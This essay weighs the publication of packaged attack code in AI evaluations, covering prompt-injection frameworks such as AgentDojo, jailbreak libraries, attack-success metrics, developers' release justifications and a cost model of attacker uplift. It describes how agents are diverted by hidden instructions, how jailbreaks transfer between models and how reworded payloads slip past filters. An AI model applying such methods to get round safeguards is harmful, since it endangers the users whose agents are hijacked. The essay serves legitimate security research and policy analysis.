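# Publishing Attack Code in AI Evaluations: What It Changes for Attackers and How Developers Weigh It

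## What does an evaluation publish when it ships attack code?

AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test AI systems by attacking them. Much of this testing uses an evaluation framework, which is software that runs an AI system through set tasks and scores the result. Many frameworks include packaged attacks, which are known attacks turned into code that runs inside the framework with little or no further work. Anyone who downloads such a framework therefore gets working code for attacks that researchers have described in papers. This code is dual use, meaning that a company can test its own model with it before launch and a stranger can attack the same model with it afterwards.

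A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something it was trained to refuse. Prompt injection targets agents, which are models that call tools such as email or a web browser and act on the results. The attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to make it do something its owner did not intend. People were writing exploits and arguing about whether to publish them long before language models existed.

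### The parts of one release

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework that measures how well agents withstand prompt injection. The framework is a good example because it is complete and people still use it. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026), for instance, reports runs of 13 models on it.

Each AgentDojo test case pairs a user task with an injection task. A user task is something an ordinary person might ask for, such as a summary of the day's appointments. An injection task is what the attacker wants, such as a bank transfer to his own account. The first version has 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks, and combining them within each setting gives 629 test cases. Testers need a fixed list so that every model is tested on the same tasks. The list gives attackers little, because they already know what they want to do.

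The tasks run in a simulated office workspace, Slack team chat, travel agency and bank, all filled with dummy data and reachable through 74 tools. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that the injected text appears where untrusted material naturally would, such as in the body of an email. The simulation lets testers run attacks without leaking anyone's real email. It also lets attackers practice unobserved, and Debenedetti and colleagues concede that attackers could use the framework to prototype new injections.

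The harness is the software around the model that feeds inputs, retries, logs and scores. The UK AI Security Institute distributes its own version of AgentDojo, and the documentation, Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, shows that the user has little to do beyond setting the model, the attack and the environment. Testers need the harness to repeat a run exactly, and they need to know which harness produced a result. The same attack on the same OpenAI model, GPT-4o, has a success rate of 47.7% on the original leaderboard and 31.4% in the UK version, which handles the agent's tool calls differently and freezes the tasks at one version.

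A harness lets an attacker make many attempts. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the effect of retrying for its January 2025 blog post, *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. When its staff tried five injection tasks 25 times each instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%.

The attack module is the code that produces the attack. In AgentDojo it is a single function that takes an injection task and returns a text for every slot the attacker controls. That text is the payload, which is the text or code that does the attacking, rather than the software that delivers and scores it. The difference matters for release decisions because a payload can work without the framework, so anyone can copy it and try it elsewhere. But testers need the payload's exact wording. When Debenedetti and colleagues changed a name in one attack,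 its success rate against GPT-4o fell from 46% to 23%.

A judge, human or automated, then decides whether an attempt succeeded. AgentDojo's judge is ordinary code that inspects the simulated world after the run, checking, for example, whether money left an account. The developers avoided using a language model because an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too. Jailbreaks usually produce only text, which a person or program has to assess. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared six automated judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 300 examples. A judge that matched fixed phrases agreed with the experts 56% of the time, while the best judge, a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, agreed 91% of the time. A good automated judge is also useful to an attacker, since it can automatically sort a thousand variants into those that worked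 and those that did not.

The verdicts add up to the attack success rate, the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) · Σ c(f_T(x_i), y)

Here g is an attack method that generates N test inputs, x_1 to x_N, each meant to elicit a behaviour y. The target model f answers each input with T tokens (word fragments), and the classifier c returns 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. Almost every symbol involves a choice that the notation does not show. Changing only the answer length T changed the measured rate by up to 30% when the classifier was a phrase matcher.

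The last part of the release is the record, which consists of run logs and results. Run logs show each step the agent took, and Invariant Labs, a company involved in building AgentDojo, put them online with details of the attack and defence in use. Testers and attackers can both read them to find out why a defence failed. The results are summary figures, such as the success rate of injections against GPT-4o, which was 92% in the Slack setting and 0% for one travel task that required two unrelated actions. Such figures save an attacker some trial and error while the tested models remain in service.

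A release may omit some of these parts. *ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, includes its own payload specifications, but users must fetch some collections of harmful tasks from the original hosts, partly because of the licences. Some developers choose gated access, releasing material only to people who have been approved or have accepted conditions.

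### From description to automation

Calling an attack "public" can mean very different things. In the most limited case, a paper describes the method, and readers who want to use the attack must build it themselves.

Authors often publish their research code too, but it helps less than one might expect. Before HD Moore built Metasploit, a framework for penetration testing (breaking into systems with the owner's permission), he spent six months on the exploit code then in circulation. In *Metasploit and Money*, Moore (2010) recalls that typical proof-of-concept exploits were useless in professional work because almost all of the code had the same faults: values fixed for one particular machine, undocumented limits, and obsolete components.

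Packaging removes such faults by fitting the attack to a common interface. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for 30 published jailbreaks, of which 22 had original code available and 8 were built from the paper's text alone. Where original code existed, its total length fell from 22,714 lines to 9,549, mainly because one shared harness replaced each paper's own. In the finished modules, on average, 82.5% of the code is shared and 17.5% is specific to the attack. These figures count the whole shared core towards every module, so the exact split depends on the core's size. Most of a runnable attack is supporting code, which packaging supplies and a paper mostly does not.

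Automation goes further, with software choosing targets or adapting its actions without a person deciding each step. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) does not count Metasploit as automation in this sense. Metasploit gave many more people access to exploits, but the set was curated and a human operator still picked the target, whereas an AI agent picks its own actions. The paper cites JadePuffer, reported in July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation that a language model carried out entirely.

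A packaged jailbreak is closer to automated use than a packaged prompt injection or exploit, at least when the model itself is the target. A jailbreak framework that already runs against ten commercial models needs little more than a new model name to run against an eleventh. AgentDojo attacks a simulated mailbox, so a real attacker would still have to get the injected text in front of someone's actual agent. An attacker with a packaged exploit has to find a machine that runs the vulnerable version.

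### Known attacks, new attacks and flaws without a patch

"Known" is also ambiguous, since it can describe a class of attack, a method within that class, or an exact payload. Hagag and colleagues write that ORBIT's attacks belong to threat classes already documented in the literature, and they also list the payload specifications among their new artifacts. Both statements can be true, but a reader told only that the attacks are known might reasonably assume that the payloads were already in circulation.

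A new attack can succeed far more often than published attacks of the same class. When CAISI tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest attack shipped with AgentDojo succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then worked with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for this model on one set of user tasks, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time, and the new attacks also worked in three environments they weren't designed for. All of these attacks were prompt injections, a class that had been public for years. CAISI published its improvements to the AgentDojo framework, but the new attacks are not publicly available, according to Inspect Evals.

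Exploits and jailbreaks also differ in what happens after publication. An exploit typically depends on one flaw in one product, and it stops working wherever someone installs the vendor's patch. Coordinated disclosure relies on this. The finder tells the affected party first and the public later, usually after a fix. Happe and colleagues contrast coordinated disclosure with full disclosure, in which the finder publishes openly to force defenders to act.

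Prompt injection fits that scheme badly. Language models take in instructions and data as one stream of text, and Debenedetti and colleagues point out that they have no formal way to tell the two apart, so there is no faulty line of code to correct. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 frontier models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. Some families of attack worked across models. Attacks that succeeded against the more robust models were especially likely to work on the less robust ones, but the reverse was not true.

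Jailbreaks also transfer between models, though unevenly. When Fang and colleagues ran their 30 modules against ten models, 20 succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. On GPT-5.1, the newest commercial model in the set though now an old one, success ranged from 0% to 94% depending on the attack. Individual payloads also become less effective over time without anyone issuing a patch. The standard AgentDojo injection succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases on the original leaderboard, but against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model about nine months newer, it succeeded in only 7.3%. An old payload may therefore be nearly harmless against a new model that still has the underlying weakness, which a better payload could exploit.

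### A short history of attack libraries

Moore set up Metasploit as a public resource for research on exploit code, according to Help Net Security's *Past, present and future of Metasploit*. Version 1.0 came out in October 2003 with 11 exploits, and version 2.0 followed six months later with 18. The security company Rapid7 bought Metasploit in late 2009. The collection passed 1,000 exploits in December 2012, by the count in Rapid7's *Metasploit Hits 1000 Exploits* (2012).

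Machine-learning researchers took up the idea for image classifiers, which an attacker can fool by altering a picture so slightly that a person sees no difference. The developers of CleverHans put a range of such attacks behind one interface to make measurements comparable. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) explains that without a standard implementation, nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a robust model or a weak implementation of the attack. The link to the older tradition was sometimes explicit. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), for example, lists a tool called deep-pwning with the subtitle "Metasploit for machine learning". By 2020, *Machine Learning in Python*, a general survey of the field, named five of these libraries.

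Language models brought the comparability problem back. Mazeika and colleagues counted at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers on automated attacks, with too little overlap to rank the methods. HarmBench, published in February 2024, ran 18 attack methods and 33 models and defences through a single pipeline. JailbreakBench followed within months. Chao and colleagues left attack implementations open because they expected attacks to vary with the defence. They instead built a public store of working jailbreak prompts with the models' responses, more a library of payloads than of modules, which they believed would benefit the community on balance. AgentDojo extended packaging to agents in June 2024. The collections have kept growing, and *TeleAI-Safety* (2025) combines 19 attacks with 29 defences and 19 ways of judging the outcome.

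Most of what these libraries contain was public in some form before anyone packaged it. The dispute over releasing them is therefore about marginal uplift, meaning how much a release adds to what an attacker could do without it. That baseline includes any paper and code already online. Debenedetti and colleagues judged the risk from AgentDojo to be "largely overshadowed" by its benefits. Fang and colleagues wrote that making known jailbreaks easier to run may lower the barrier to misuse. Neither group measured the effect on actual attackers, so whether packaging an already public attack matters remains an open question.

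## What reasons do developers give for publishing it?

Authors who publish attack code tend to defend the decision in a short passage near the end of the paper, under a heading such as "Ethics" or "Broader Impact". The same few reasons recur across six of these passages, written between 2020 and 2026, which cover attacks on image classifiers, chatbots and agents, as well as hacking by agents.

### Six releases

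Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences, most of them for image classifiers, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), and released the code for every attack. Before publishing, they wrote to the researchers who had proposed each defence and offered code or sample inputs that defeated it, so that those researchers could check the result. They received replies confirming the result for twelve of the defences.

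Three years later, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) turned to language models in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*. They used altered images to make open models that accept both pictures and text produce abusive language, and succeeded in every case. Existing text-only attacks mostly failed, but the group conjectured that a better one would work. A month later, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) presented one in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searches for a suffix, a string of often meaningless text that makes a model comply when a user adds it to a harmful request. They shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic before releasing the program.

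*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) released a framework for evaluating hacking skills. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into deliberately vulnerable programs to find a secret string. The release also includes an agent that attempts the tasks and, for each task, a script that solves it.

The two most recent statements concern applications built on language models. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested which defences stop which risks on a list kept by OWASP, a community project on software security. He released 17 attack probes, 60 attack templates with 300 reworded versions, and four small dummy applications to run them against. He did not release the engine that ran the main tests. Hagag and colleagues released ORBIT, a framework for testing groups of agents, under a permissive open-source licence. It supports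 four kinds of attack: harmful requests from a user, prompt injection, a compromised agent inside the group, and collusion between agents.

### The argument they share

None of the six groups sets out the whole argument in order. Put together, it has four premises:

1. The attacks are already public.
2. Packaging them adds little to what attackers can do.
3. Defenders gain more from the release than attackers do.
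4. Withholding the code would cost more than it saves.

Packaging an already public attack as usable code may still help attackers, because someone can read the paper and lack the skill or time to build anything from it. Release can still be right if defenders gain more than attackers do, which is how people usually defend Metasploit. Even then, a partial release, such as a framework without its newest payloads, may be better, so developers also need a reason to release everything.

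A premise counts here as argued if the release passage gives a reason, an example or a source for it, and as asserted if the passage states it without support. The six passages compare as follows.

| Authors | Already public | Packaging adds little | Defenders gain more | Withholding costs more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and colleagues (2020) | Omit | Argue: no deployed system relies on the defences | Assert | Argue: disclosure lets others learn |
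| Carlini and colleagues (2023) | Omit | Argue: attackers have easier options | Argue: analogy with code-breaking | Argue: false sense of security |
| Zou and colleagues (2023) | Assert | Argue: manual jailbreaks are widespread | Omit | Argue: others would find the method |
| Zhang and colleagues (2024) | Argue: earlier releases | Argue: agents are weak | Argue: analogy with Metasploit | Argue: black markets, reproducibility |
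| Maiorano (2026) | Argue: public sources | Argue: dummy targets, withheld engine | Assert | Omit |
| Hagag and colleagues (2026) | Assert | Argue: reuse depends on architecture | Argue: testing defences gets cheaper | Omit |

All six argue that their release adds little, and the grounds differ almost completely from one to the next. None of them measured it.

### That the attacks are already public

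Zhang and colleagues make this argument in the most detail. They cite similar code that others had already released, including a penetration-testing tool that Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito published in 2023, and conclude that "any marginal increase in risk would be minimal". They could also have pointed out that the competition organisers had already published the challenges with detailed solutions.

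This reasoning has no natural stopping point, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. *HackWorld* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), for instance, cited earlier frameworks and called its own "a natural progression rather than a novel risk". Small steps can add up to a large change that no developer has to account for when releasing its own work.

Hagag and colleagues give two reasons for thinking ORBIT's risk is bounded. The first, which also concerns what is already public, is that the attacks "instantiate threat classes already documented in the prior literature" and ORBIT introduces "no novel attack capability". Their background section cites earlier work on all four kinds of attack. But the claim covers classes of attack, not the new payload specifications, which include catalogues of side tasks for a compromised agent and of software vulnerabilities split between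 colluding agents.

The main question is whether a new payload in an old class of attack counts as a new capability. Such a payload can make a practical difference. In CAISI's tests, the best new prompt injection succeeded far more often than the strongest one packaged with AgentDojo.

Maiorano's argument has a similar problem. He writes that anyone could assemble his attack collection from OWASP and academic sources. That is plausible for the techniques, but the text of the 300 reworded versions is new. A language model wrote them under instructions to keep each attack's intent while avoiding words that might give it away. They also got past a simple phrase filter more often than the original templates did. The filter blocked 5 of the 300 rewordings (2%), compared with 6 of the 60 originals (10%).

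Zou and colleagues say that their techniques "have appeared in similar forms in the literature previously", and they trace the main elements of their method to earlier work. They attribute the attack's reliability to the careful combination of those elements. In one test, which required an open model to produce an exact target string, their method succeeded 88% of the time and the best earlier method 25%. They say that working attacks like theirs did not exist yet, even though the elements were public, because earlier researchers had mostly worked on easier problems, such as fooling programs that classify text.

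This premise is the easiest of the four to check. A sceptic can check each item in a release for payloads or methods with no earlier public source, then test those and previously public ones on the same target. If the new items work much better, the premise is false for that release, even if it is true of the class as a whole.

Tramèr et al. and Carlini et al. don't rely on this premise in their release statements, so their claim to do little harm depends entirely on the next one.

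### That packaging adds little

Carlini and colleagues argue that attackers had easier options than the paper's attacks. These attacks were "currently restricted to the white-box setting", in which the attacker has the entire model, so they did not apply directly to closed models such as GPT-4. Someone who has an open model doesn't need to defeat its safety training, because he can download the base model, the version from before that training. People had also already written prompts by hand that made production models misbehave.

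The point about base models is a good one for an attacker who wants harmful text on his own computer, but it fails for any open model whose developer publishes only the safety-trained version. It also doesn't cover an attacker who wants to hijack somebody else's assistant, since running an unrestricted model at home doesn't give him access to a stranger's email. Carlini and colleagues themselves thought their attacks would probably be practical when an honest user passes on an attacker's material.

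The white-box restriction protects closed models less than one might expect, because an attack built using one model's weights may also work on a model whose weights the attacker has never seen. Zou and colleagues built their suffixes on open models and, by trying several in turn, got harmful answers from GPT-3.5 on 86.6% of their test requests and from GPT-4 on nearly half. Developers can still fall back on the argument that handwritten jailbreaks already worked, and Zou and colleagues use it too. They call the direct added harm "small for the time being" but expect the risks to grow as models begin to act on their own.

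Zhang and colleagues also base their claim on what agents could do at the time. They write that agents' inability to complete difficult tasks "limits the risk they pose". The best model solved 17.5% of the tasks in a single unaided attempt, and no model working unaided solved a task that had taken the fastest human team more than 11 minutes. The hardest task had taken nearly 25 hours. Agents have since become able to complete difficult tasks. The group foresaw this possibility, warning that agents may soon "substantially outclass" older tools and that releasing the framework may hasten this.

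Three of the six statements rest partly on conditions that their authors described as current or expected to change. Published code stays available after those conditions change. None of the three statements gives a capability level or date at which the authors would revisit the decision.

Tramèr and colleagues did not believe that any deployed system depended on the thirteen defences, so their code had no obvious victim. Their main finding offers a second reason to publish, though they do not mention it in their release statement. They found that a good attack has to be tailored to a particular defence, and that no automated tool can do the tailoring. If this is right, code that breaks one defence is of limited use against another. They concede that someone could apply their general method to a deployed system, and they call that possibility "unavoidable".

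Maiorano defends publishing on the grounds that his targets are dummy applications and the engine is not included. He writes that the payloads are for those applications and contain nothing that would work on a real deployment without adaptation. This seems too strong for jailbreaks, which are plain text that anyone can paste elsewhere. He also sent the 60 templates and their rewordings to a fifth target, which ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash behind the same phrase filter, and recorded the same number of blocks, 6 for the templates and 5 for the rewordings. We can't tell how many of the others succeeded, because the test counted only error codes and one fixed refusal phrase as blocks. But it does show that moving the payloads from a dummy to a real model took little work.

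Withholding the engine is also a weak safeguard. The release statement lists this among the factors that reduce the risk, but the paper's note on data availability says that Maiorano withheld the engine for "intellectual-property reasons". Withholding something for commercial reasons can still reduce harm. But the same note says that a scanner of about 200 lines is enough to rerun the rewording test, so the missing part is quick to replace.

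Hagag and colleagues' second reason is that ORBIT's attacks work through the way agents connect, take turns and share memory, so reusing them against a real system "depends on matching specific architectural choices" as well as on the payload. While a jailbreak needs only a model to talk to, an attack that relies on collusion needs two agents with suitable roles and a way to coordinate.

How far this bounds the risk depends on the attack:

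- **Collusion and compromised agents.** The reason fits these well. An attacker who wants to use a compromised agent must also gain control of one inside the target system, which is a further obstacle that the release statement does not mention.
- **Harmful requests and prompt injection.** The reason fits these poorly. A harmful request needs no particular architecture, and a single agent can read a file with hidden instructions in it. In ORBIT's own tests, harmful browser requests succeeded against a single Qwen agent 17% of the time and against a coordinated team 36% of the time, so architecture affected the success rate but the attack did not require a team.

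ORBIT also makes architectures easy to copy. Users specify in a configuration file which components communicate with each other, and ORBIT includes several common layouts. An attacker who knows how a target is organised could rehearse on a replica, but learning how it is organised may be hard for many private systems.

Some of these arguments are also weak because they focus on skilled attackers. Maiorano weighs the benefits against the uplift that "a sophisticated attacker would gain", and Zou and colleagues say that "any dedicated team" would eventually have discovered their method. Such attackers gain least from ready-made code because they could have written it themselves, whereas the concern about packaging is mostly about people who couldn't.

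Researchers could settle much of this by giving some participants only the paper and others the packaged code, then comparing the time, money and success of each group at different skill levels. A large gap would refute the premise, especially if it appeared among people with little training. A rise in real attacks after a release would also count against it, unless similar attacks for which no code had been released rose at the same time.

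### That defenders gain more

Zhang and colleagues compare their agent to Metasploit and OWASP Nettacker, two open-source tools for penetration testing. They write that people widely adopted such tools, knowing that criminals could use them, because the benefits "vastly outweigh the risks". They cite a 2018 paper for this claim and give no figures of their own.

The comparison with Metasploit is hard to reconcile with the group's claim about risk. An agent that solves only the easier tasks poses little danger, but it also isn't much use for penetration testing. Once the agent is good enough to resemble Metasploit, its weakness no longer limits the risk. The group's reply is that measurement is useful even when agents perform badly, because governments need evidence of what agents can do before they regulate them. But that benefit comes from the benchmark, and the Metasploit analogy doesn't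 support it.

Carlini and colleagues compare their work to cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes. Designing a secure cipher requires understanding how people break ciphers, and the researchers believe the same holds for models that must resist attack. This is a strong argument for studying attacks and publishing the findings, but it has less bearing on how easy the code should be to run.

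It also assumes that defenders can turn the knowledge into a lasting fix, as cryptographers can by replacing a broken cipher with a better one. Zou and colleagues had warned the companies, so they expected the particular examples in their paper to stop working, but they wrote that it was unclear how to address the underlying problem, "if at all". Perhaps for that reason, they never say that defenders will gain more than attackers. They only hope that the research will clarify the dangers.

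Tramèr and colleagues "firmly believe" that the help to researchers "significantly outweighs" the help to malicious actors, but they give no way to compare the two. They had good evidence that researchers needed help, because all thirteen defences failed even though nearly all of the original authors had tested their own against attacks designed to get round them. They also ask other researchers not to use their attacks as templates for future tests, because a defence can resist a known attack and remain weak. By their own account, then, researchers gain more from the worked examples and the chance to check the results than from a ready-made test.

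Maiorano says that publication gives companies a baseline for measuring their own applications, and that this benefit outweighs the help it gives attackers. Hagag and colleagues argue that ORBIT helps defence research more than it helps attackers.

This premise would be hard to refute outright because there is no common unit for comparing improved defences with easier attacks. But there would be strong evidence against it if few defenders ran the code or changed anything because of it, while attackers demonstrably used it. The same would be true if developers tuned their defences to the released attacks and those defences then failed against slight variations.

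### That withholding costs more than it saves

Zhang and colleagues treat withholding as a real alternative, listing four earlier papers whose authors released their code and three whose authors withheld the details. They take their main argument against restriction from a 2015 article by Rad on dual-use technology in computer security. It holds that malicious actors can buy equivalent tools on black markets that law-abiding people cannot use, so restrictions may hinder the benefits more than the harms. The article predates language-model agents by years, and Zhang and colleagues do not address in their release statement whether attackers could buy an equivalent agent in 2024.

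They also argue that publishing code helps science by making results easier to reproduce. Publication does not guarantee reproducibility, they write, but "obscurity can ensure irreproducibility". For example, the UK AI Safety Institute (as it was then called) and OpenAI had both tested models on capture-the-flag tasks without releasing the tests, so outsiders could not easily run them.

Zou and colleagues argue that secrecy would have achieved little because others would have found the method anyway. They do not estimate how long that would have taken. A delay of a few weeks would have made little difference, while a delay of two years might have let companies prepare. They avoided quoting full attack prompts in their discussion to "mitigate harm", although the program they released can generate more of them.

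Carlini and colleagues worry that if nobody studies how models fail under attack, developers will release unsafe models out of a "false sense of security". Tramèr and colleagues appeal to their field's custom of coordinated disclosure (they call it responsible disclosure), which ends with publication so that everyone can learn. The custom suited their case unusually well because they had thirteen identifiable sets of authors to notify. The release statements for Cybench and ORBIT don't mention notifying anyone, and it is hard to see whom their developers would have notified.

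Most of these reasons support publishing the finding, but far fewer support publishing code that anyone can run. Developers can dispel a false sense of security by reporting that an attack worked, and they can tell the affected parties privately how to repeat it. Reproducibility is the reason most directly related to code, but even then developers could share the code only with other researchers.

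The two statements from 2026 leave this premise out. Hagag and colleagues argue that the lack of shared tools has slowed defence research, but they don't consider what researchers would have lost if ORBIT had come without its new payloads. Maiorano withheld the engine needed to rerun his main tests in full, though he offers it to reviewers on request. He maintains that outsiders can still recompute every figure from the saved results, so researchers evidently lost only a little by not having the engine.

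Comparisons of this kind could refute the premise more generally. If researchers with gated access, or with only a description, reproduced results and built defences about as quickly as researchers with open code, withholding the code would do little to slow that work. If attackers also failed to find an equivalent elsewhere, withholding it would prevent a good deal of harm, and the case for full release would have to rest on other grounds.

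## How much does ready-made attack code save an attacker?

All six groups of developers argued that packaging known attacks adds little to what attackers can do, but none measured this. Other researchers have come closer to measuring it by timing how long AI agents take to turn a published jailbreak into working code, and by running attacks with and without the parts that a release would supply. How much the code saves an attacker depends on which work or expenses it replaces.

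### What an attack costs

An attacker has to find a method, get working code for it, adapt the code to the target, run it, and make use of the result. A packaged attack removes most of the work of getting code and some of the work of finding a method, because a library of attacks is also a list of methods. It helps less with adaptation, and it does nothing for the last step. Someone who has tricked a company's email agent into forwarding its invoices still has to find a way to make money from them.

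Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) break attacks down in a similar way in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They divide a cyberattack into seven stages, from scouting the target to acting on the final goal, and judge how much time, effort and knowledge each stage takes and how easily the attacker can repeat it elsewhere. Demanding stages such as exploit development, they write, have limited complex attacks to well-resourced actors. They aim to measure how much AI models make each stage easier, but the same breakdown would also work for assessing a code release.

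A simple formula shows how these costs combine:

cost per success = (F/n + r) / p

F is the one-off cost of getting working code, including any adaptation to the target. The attacker makes n attempts, each of which costs r to run and succeeds with probability p. In total he pays F + nr and can expect np successes. Dividing the total cost by the expected number of successes gives the formula. The cost of using each result is extra.

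The F/n term explains much of ordinary cybercrime. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding a flaw and developing an exploit. Criminals pay that cost once, so they prefer software with many users. An exploit for a program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper than one for a program with 10 million, but it isn't a thousand times cheaper.

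Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker values his time at $50 an hour. Building an attack from a paper would take him 40 hours, so F is $2,000. Installing a packaged version would take one hour, so F is $50. In both cases, each attempt costs $0.50 and half succeed.

| Attempts | Cost per success, own code | Cost per success, packaged code | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $401 | $11 | 36 |
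| 1,000 | $5.00 | $1.10 | 4.5 |
| 100,000 | $1.04 | $1.00 | 1.04 |

The package saves the attacker $1,950 in every row, so it matters most to attackers who make few attempts. The saving is almost the whole cost of an attack with ten planned attempts, but about 4% of the cost of one with 100,000.

Ready-made code also matters a great deal to anyone who couldn't write it. For them, F is what they would have to pay someone else to write it, and if they can't find or afford anyone, the attack doesn't happen. A package then makes the attack possible, and an average saving in dollars wouldn't reflect that. Carlini and colleagues assume that an attacker can exchange time for money, which they call simplistic. The assumption is reasonable for the criminal groups they have in mind, but much less so for a teenager with a laptop.

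Code can also change p, and this effect does not shrink as the attacker makes more attempts. If a home-made version lacks a retry or gets a default setting wrong, and succeeds half as often as it should, the attacker needs twice as many attempts per success on average.

### Half an hour per jailbreak

For jailbreaks, the best evidence on F comes from Jailbreak Foundry, which Fang and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. It uses three AI agents to turn papers describing attacks into working code modules. A planner reads a paper and writes a specification with the attack's steps, its default settings and the exact wording of any templates. A coder turns the specification into a module and tests it until it runs. An auditor then compares the code with the specification line by line and lists any faults for the coder to fix, up to a fixed number of rounds.

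Each finished module was then tested with the same target model, requests and, where feasible, judge as in the original paper. If a module fell more than 10 points short of the published success rate, a longer-running agent made one attempt to repair it. Six of the 30 attacks went through this step, and five of them improved.

Building a module took 28.2 minutes on average, with a range of 3 to 96 minutes, including the coder's own tests but not the final evaluation. The finished modules' success rates were on average 0.26 percentage points higher than the published ones. This average makes the system look somewhat more accurate than it is, because overshoots cancel shortfalls. Individual modules ranged from 16 points below the published rate to 20 points above it, and the typical gap in either direction was 5.7 points. Gaps of this size are a problem for a scientist trying to reproduce a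 result, but they would make little difference to an attacker.

Gemini 3 Pro did the planning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 the coding, GPT-5.1 Codex the auditing and Claude Code the later repairs. Stronger models have appeared since, so half an hour is more likely to overstate the time needed today than to understate it, unless the newer models' safeguards stop them from helping.

An attacker who can't get those models to cooperate could try one whose weights he can download. Fang and colleagues tested something close to this on three attacks, replacing one agent at a time with Kimi K2.5. Replacing the coder or the auditor changed success rates by less than 9 points. Replacing the planner made almost no difference to the simplest attack, but it cut the success rate of GTA, a complex attack carried out over several turns of conversation, from 100% to 46%. Oddly, removing the planner altogether did less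 harm, leaving GTA's success rate at 94%.

The 28.2-minute figure also depends on the attacker already having Jailbreak Foundry. Someone starting with only a jailbreak paper and a chatbot would have to build the agents' instructions, the common interface and the test harness, or manage without them. By publishing their code, Fang and colleagues lowered F for the 30 attacks they had packaged and also for jailbreaks that nobody has published yet. They acknowledge that this "may lower the barrier for misuse". But they state on a backup slide for their ICML talk that they "do not publish operational attack recipes", which is hard to reconcile with releasing a public tool that turns attack papers into running code.

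The code is less than half its original length mostly because it drops each paper's own harness, so the reduction is weaker evidence of help to attackers than it looks. The code for one attack, ReNeLLM, shrank from 2,081 lines to 390, but an attacker who wanted only that attack could have run the original.

The common interface lets an attacker try all 30 attacks on one target and keep the best, which may be worth more than the saving in F. Against GPT-5.1, the 30 modules succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, and the best one succeeded 94% of the time. After finding the best attack, he needs about a third as many attempts per success as he would at the average rate. Without the common interface, few people would make that search, because they would have to assemble 30 separate research repositories, each with its own dependencies and log format.

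All of this concerns text jailbreaks that don't require the target's weights. Fang and colleagues didn't package prompt injections or exploits, for which adapting the attack to the target is a larger share of the work.

### What the original code adds to the paper

Fang and colleagues also tested how much the official code helped. They had the agents build each of five attacks twice, once from the paper's text alone and once from the text plus the code. Success averaged 66.5% without the code and 86.3% with it. The original papers reported an average of 77.0% for the same attacks, so on average the agents beat the published results only when they had the code.

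The gains varied widely. ABJ gained 5.2 points, EquaCode 5.3, two versions of an attack called SATA 10.1 and 34.8, and GTA 48.6. EquaCode is little more than a template, which a paper can print in full. Papers tend to leave out retry rules, default values and the exact format of the output passed between steps, and a complicated attack has more of these details to get wrong. Fang and colleagues concluded that the official code mainly settled such details and seldom added to the attack's basic mechanism.

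Raising p from 66.5% to 86.3% cuts the cost per success by 23%. For GTA, the cost per success falls by nearly half. An attacker who makes 100,000 attempts still gets these savings, but gains almost nothing from a lower F.

The average gain of about 20 points is probably too high for jailbreaks in general. Fang and colleagues chose the five attacks partly because their modules had exceeded the published results by the widest margins, and two of the five come from a single paper. In the full set of 30, which is less selective, the 22 modules built with official code averaged about 2 points above their papers' results, while the 8 built from text alone averaged about 4.5 points below, judging by the success rates listed for each attack. The two groups contain different attacks, so the gap of roughly 6 points doesn't isolate the effect of having code, but it suggests that many jailbreak papers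 contain nearly everything an AI agent needs. The same conclusion appears on another backup slide: "Paper-only is still viable".

Developers' claim that packaging adds little is therefore well supported for a simple jailbreak whose paper is already public, and it gets stronger as rebuilding gets easier. The claim is weaker for an elaborate jailbreak. The evidence also comes entirely from AI agents set up by competent researchers, not from novices trying to get an attack to work.

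### Instructions in place of code

A newer system works without attack-specific code. *Paper2Skill* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) converts a jailbreak paper into a "Skill", a package of instructions and templates. An AI agent reads the Skill and writes a new attack for each harmful request the tester wants to try. Shared software then sends the attack to the target and judges the answer.

Skills take few tokens to build but many to use. Building them from six papers took an average of 33,166 tokens per paper, compared with 3.86 million for a sample of 12 Jailbreak Foundry modules, or about 116 times as many. The agent then used another 70,317 tokens for every test case it wrote. In the formula, Wu and colleagues lowered F and raised r.

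If running a Jailbreak Foundry module used no tokens, Jailbreak Foundry would use fewer tokens in total than Skills after about 54 cases. The true figure could be higher or lower. Many modules also call a language model, which favours Skills, but 3.24 million of Jailbreak Foundry's tokens were cached, and cached tokens typically cost less. Either way, Skills suit someone who wants a few answers, and F matters most to people who make few attempts.

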